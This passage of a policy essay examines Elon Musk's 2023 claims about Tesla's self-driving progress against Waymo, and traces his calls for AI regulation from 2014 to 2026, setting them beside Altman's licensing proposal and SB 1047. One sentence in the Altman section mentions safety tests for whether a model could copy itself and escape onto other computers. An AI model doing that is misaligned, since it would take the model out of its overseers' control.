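His evidence was that he had recently, for the first time, driven around Austin and San Francisco for several days without a safety-related intervention. That was progress, but a few days of driving isn't enough to show that a car is safe without a driver. If a car covers n miles without an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, at the 95% confidence level. For 500 miles, that is about one intervention every 170 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles, so Tesla would need about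 1.5 million miles without a crash to show that its cars did at least as well.

Musk had been bolder at the shareholder meeting, where, according to CleanTechnica, he said that FSD would eventually be ten times safer than a person and that "it's not going to be a contest, frankly". He told Faber that an autonomous car might be worth five times as much as an ordinary one, because it could work as a taxi for about 50 hours a week, while an ordinary car is driven for only 10 or 12. But a car that works five times as many hours also wears out sooner, and millions of new taxis would push fares down.

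He also predicted that Tesla would have "a sort of ChatGPT moment" in 2023, or 2024 at the latest, when 3 million cars would suddenly be able to drive themselves with nobody inside. Neither forecast came true. FSD still needed a driver watching the road at the end of 2023 and at the end of 2024, by which time Tesla had added "Supervised" to the software's name. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it.

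Driverless operation came later and grew gradually. According to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles in late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September. That is about a third of a mile for each of the 3 million cars in Musk's forecast. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving.

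Musk told Faber that Tesla's cars could become fully autonomous with a software update. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, which summarizes Electrek's reporting, he said at the December 2026 shareholder meeting that HW3, an older Tesla computer, had a hardware bug that left it with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. About 4 million cars have that computer. A software update can't fix the bug, though the bug doesn't prove that those cars can never drive themselves.

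### The lead over Waymo

Musk said Tesla was so far ahead in real-world AI that he wasn't sure who was second. He told Faber that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, could operate only in "a very limited geography with very tightly mapped streets", and that its cars stopped working when they came across an accident or road construction. He said Tesla basically had a general solution.

He was comparing different things. FSD worked on far more roads than Waymo but needed a human ready to correct it, while Waymo was already carrying passengers in a few places with nobody at the wheel. Tesla could lead in the range of roads it covered while Waymo led in reliability, which a driverless taxi service needs first. In August 2026 Waymo called the attempt to develop driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read this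 as a criticism of Tesla. A system that rarely needs help can look nearly finished even though its remaining failures are the hardest to remove.

Waymo is still ahead in late 2026. Kothari puts its total at over 200 million autonomous miles and calls it the US leader in paid driverless rides and in the number of cities served. In October Tesla's robotaxis covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week, and Musk declared it no contest. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week nationally. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes Waymo adding that coverage in five areas within a week that month. Tesla has recently grown fast enough that it may catch up, but it didn't have the lead Musk claimed in 2023.

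Musk also told Faber that if Tesla had to build a language model as good as ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Microsoft had to build a self-driving car, Tesla would win. The closest thing to a test of that claim was Grok, which xAI released in November 2023, eight months after the company was founded. But Musk said at the 2026 trial that xAI had "partly" trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models.

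## Musk's calls for AI regulation, before and after the meeting

Musk had asked for AI regulation many times by May 2023, but probably not on the day of the shareholder meeting. CNBC's transcript of the interview with Faber contains no such request. He came closest when he spoke of taking whatever actions would reduce the risk, but he didn't say who should take them. Faber gave him a chance to raise the subject by mentioning that Altman had been "on the Hill" that day. Musk agreed that AI disinformation was a serious concern, then described what Twitter was doing about it.

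The evidence about the meeting itself is less direct. Neither Reuters nor CNBC's *Tesla 2023 shareholder meeting* reported a call for AI regulation. The machine-made summary at Tesla Motors Club, which covers the recording in five-minute blocks, doesn't include one either. The only regulations it mentions are the differing state rules that complicated Tesla's car insurance business. All three could have omitted a passing remark, so they don't prove that Musk made no such call.

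### The investor day in March

Musk did ask for regulation at the investor day on 1 March. The speakers took questions at the end, according to *Elon Musk calls AI 'dangerous technology' and suggests regulatory oversight* (Erskine, 2023), and an investor asked whether Tesla planned to use AI to help build its cars.

Musk didn't expect that any time soon, and joked that by then "there's no point in any of us working". He then went beyond the question, saying "We need some kind of, like, regulatory authority or something overseeing AI development", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. He wanted the authority to make sure AI served the public interest. He called AI "quite dangerous technology" and feared that he "may have done some things to accelerate it".

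He was most likely thinking of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT three months earlier. He seemed less worried about Tesla. He called its self-driving work "obviously useful" and said the company was doing good things in AI, but then he paused, sighed and said he didn't know what to say about it. Although he regretted having sped AI up, he had appeared earlier that week to confirm reports that he was recruiting a team to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

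The answer sounds improvised, and it left open whether the new authority would have any power over Tesla. It also assumed that AI was a threat, which other prominent technologists denied. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says A.I. is ‘quite dangerous technology’*, contrasted it with a podcast interview in which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates answered a question about strong AI with "It's fine, there's no threat." Gates added that people had to provoke chatbots quite a bit to make them look stupid. That is a fair defence of the chatbots of 2023, but it doesn't address the much more capable systems that worried Musk.

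Tesla's March investor day and May annual meeting are easy to confuse. They shared a venue, and at both events Tesla showed a video of Optimus and a question from the audience led Musk to talk about overseeing AI. According to 42HOW, Musk began his May presentation with Master Plan Part 3, Tesla's plan for moving the world to sustainable energy, which the company had unveiled at the investor day. Press reports add to the confusion. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says AI is 'dangerous technology' and needs regulating* (2023) called the questioner at the March event a shareholder, while Reuters called the same person an analyst. Someone who reads the Business Insider article could easily assume that the exchange took place at the shareholder meeting.

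In March Musk wanted a public authority to oversee AI, and in May he said that he needed to oversee it at Tesla himself. A company can have both a careful chief executive and a regulator, but only the regulator could put an outside check on Musk's decisions.

### From Obama to the Senate forum

Musk's public support for AI regulation goes back at least to October 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that he was increasingly inclined to favour some oversight, perhaps both national and international. In April 2023 he tweeted that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Barack Obama "to encourage AI regulation" instead of promoting Tesla or SpaceX. Mollman (2023) noted in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. Musk didn't say whether that was the meeting he meant, and he gave no details of what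 he had proposed.

Musk made his fullest argument for regulating AI on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island. When Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs, Musk replied that governments normally regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened, the public has protested and years have passed. He thought society could survive that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because their failures harm some people but not civilization as a whole. He argued that AI could threaten civilization, so regulating it only after a disaster would be too late.

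He then said companies couldn't solve the problem themselves because any company that doesn't build AI will lose to a competitor that does, and shareholders will question managers who slow down, according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. He wanted regulators to make every company pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to go on. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and rocket launches. He said even people who dislike regulation wouldn't want to abolish the FAA and trust manufacturers not to cut corners in a bad quarter.

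This is the collective action problem that Pichai later saw in the pause. It is a stronger reason to regulate than the one Musk gave Faber, because only a government can bind every company at once. But a state or national regulator can bind only the companies within its reach, and countries compete in the same way.

SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that some governors asked how they could regulate something they didn't understand. Musk accepted that governments lacked insight. A few weeks later, after Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and others had criticised his warnings, he proposed a two-stage approach on a Tesla earnings call. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him distinguishing "insight" from "oversight". He said the government should first find out what is going on and then decide which rules would protect the public. He added that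 he wasn't asking anyone to stop developing AI, which was a milder position than the compulsory pause he had described to the governors in July.

Musk made his most specific proposal for AI regulation in April 2023, in a television interview with Tucker Carlson of Fox News. In *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*, Duffy and Maruf quote him describing an agency that would begin with a group seeking insight into AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, and then propose rules. He hoped that the major companies would accept the rules "grudgingly", according to PYMNTS. American agencies already make rules in roughly this way. They publish a draft, take comments and issue a final version with the force of law, which often takes more than a year. Musk had said in 2017 that acting late would be fatal, but he didn't explain what would restrain the companies while his agency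 was still learning.

His silence on 16 May doesn't seem to reflect a change of mind. Fortune (2023) reported that a month later, in France, he again called for strong regulation and described advanced AI as a "risk to the public". On 13 September he joined almost two dozen executives, advocates and sceptics at a closed forum in the US Senate. During a break he told reporters that the key point was the need for "a referee". Afterwards he said he thought Congress would probably create a regulatory agency, without proposing a design for it.

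He used the same word on 2 November, in a conversation with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, after a summit on AI safety. He conceded that regulation would be annoying but said that "having a referee is a good thing", according to Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*. Euronews' *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak discuss 'disruptive force' of AI* (2023) reports that he saw a role for governments "when the public safety is at risk". He also doubted that governments could keep up with AI, and suggested that transparency and oversight would help even before there were firm rules, according to CryptoSlate. He praised Sunak for inviting China. China's involvement matters for his argument about competition because an American rule can't slow a Chinese laboratory.

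The referee comparison fits that argument well, because a referee applies the same rules to both teams and can penalise either. Referees don't write the rules, though, and Musk said little about what they should be.

### Altman's licensing proposal

Altman was much more concrete when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on the day of Tesla's meeting. Senator John Kennedy asked him which rules he would choose, and Altman listed three. A new agency would license any AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. The standards would include tests for specific dangers, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check whether models met the standards.

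| Occasion | Who would regulate | What they would cover | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk to US governors, July 2017 | Government regulators | Companies racing to build AI | Make all of them pause until it is safe to go on |
| Musk on Tesla's earnings call, August 2017 | "The government" | Risks to the public | Gather information, then set rules |
| Musk at the investor day, March 2023 | "Some kind of" authority | AI development | Oversight, without details |
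| Musk to Carlson, April 2023 | A new agency | AI, with no threshold | Study AI, consult the industry, propose rules |
| Altman to the Senate, 16 May 2023 | A new US agency | Models above a capability threshold | Grant and withdraw licences, set safety tests, require audits |
| Musk at the Senate forum, September 2023 | A "referee" | No details | No details |
| Musk to Sunak, November 2023 | Governments | AI that puts public safety at risk | Transparency and oversight, perhaps before firm rules |

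Musk left open whether companies could go ahead while officials were still studying the problem. Under Altman's proposal, a company without a licence could not. Licensing also carries a risk that Musk's vaguer requests avoided. A company that already has lawyers, safety staff and a working relationship with the agency will get a licence more easily than a new one, so Altman's proposal might protect OpenAI from competition.

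*Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licences at the September forum, while other companies favoured them. Two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had by then introduced legislation to require licences for high-risk AI systems. Altman himself later moved away from licensing, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

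### Vagueness, self-interest and Tesla's own regulators

Supporting regulation in general commits an executive to almost nothing. Chuck Schumer, the senator who organised the forum, asked everyone in the room whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and everyone raised a hand. The participants still disagreed about licences, and Congress passed no general AI law as a result. Musk's call for a referee committed him to no more than raising a hand did.

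In Musk's defence, it isn't an entrepreneur's job to draft statutes, and he had a reason for leaving the details until later, since rules written by people who don't understand a technology may ban harmless things and miss dangerous ones. He had also signed the pause letter, which listed specific measures. But he had been asking governments to gain insight into AI since 2017, and after six years he could have said what they should have learned.

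A second objection is that regulation would delay Musk's rivals while his own company caught up. This is weaker than the similar charge against the pause, because the effect depends on the rule. A ban on training anything beyond the best existing model helps companies that are behind, while a fixed compliance cost hurts them. Safety testing that costs $10 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a company with $1 billion in sales but 10% from one with $100 million. X.AI had no product in the spring of 2023, so licensing then would probably have hurt it more than OpenAI.

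The public had more reason to worry about the industry as a whole. Musk wanted the agency he proposed to consult AI companies before writing rules, and Hawley complained that the Senate was inviting "all the biggest monopolists" to advise it behind closed doors. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, estimated the attendees' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that such a gathering could represent the public. Regulators need technical knowledge that companies have, but they can get it by requiring companies to hand over test results, without letting them shape the rules.

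The most awkward objection to Musk's calls for regulation is his own record with regulators. The Reuters report on the investor day noted that he had often clashed with securities and road-safety officials, and that federal and state authorities were examining Tesla's self-driving work. US safety regulators had just forced Tesla to recall FSD. AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017) reports that even in his speech to the governors that year, he first asked some of them to lift laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

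Musk told Carlson that he was not a "regulatory maverick" and that the rules for a single production car in the United States would fill the room, according to the Fox News text in Observer-Reporter. He said a large rocket might need approval from half a dozen or more federal agencies. He also said that his companies complied with their regulators and generally agreed with them. His request about car sales is easy to reconcile with this, because the laws on car sales protect dealers rather than safety.

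Musk's disputes over safety are harder to reconcile with his calls for AI regulation. In September 2024 the FAA, his model of a good regulator, proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for breaking the terms of its launch licences, and Musk threatened to sue the agency for overreach. His case for regulating AI rests on the premise that companies under competitive pressure will resist, so the threat doesn't refute it. But the threat suggests that he would fight an AI regulator whose decisions went against him, and that the regulator would need enough legal power to win.

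### SB 1047 and after

Musk's best reply to the charge of vagueness was his endorsement, in August 2024, of SB 1047, a bill before California's legislature. It would have applied to AI models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused or threatened catastrophic harm. Musk called the decision "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill.

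Musk's support for the bill counts for more than his earlier statements because xAI was building a huge computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the bill would almost certainly have covered its next models. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk was accepting the same duties for his own company, though a cynic could still say he was happy to inconvenience OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

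Musk had more influence over federal policy a few months later. He spent more than $250 million helping to elect Donald Trump and then led the administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency, until the end of May 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked an order by President Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. That requirement was close to the insight Musk had asked for in 2017. Musk isn't known to have objected, and the administration created no AI regulator while he served in it.

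Musk's companies have fought several state laws on AI. X sued California in November 2024 and Minnesota in April 2025 over restrictions on election deepfakes. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and compel speech. None of these laws is mainly about catastrophic risk, so opposing them is consistent with supporting SB 1047. xAI made a similar distinction in Europe in July 2025, when it agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI but not to the chapters on transparency and copyright. Declining the transparency chapter is harder to reconcile with what Musk told Sunak about transparency.

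By late 2026 Musk's AI business belonged to SpaceX, which had accepted some outside checks. SpaceX is one of six companies that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with Trump on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the other five companies, so the accord reduces the fear of falling behind that Musk described to the governors. But it is voluntary, and a company under enough pressure can abandon it without breaking the law.
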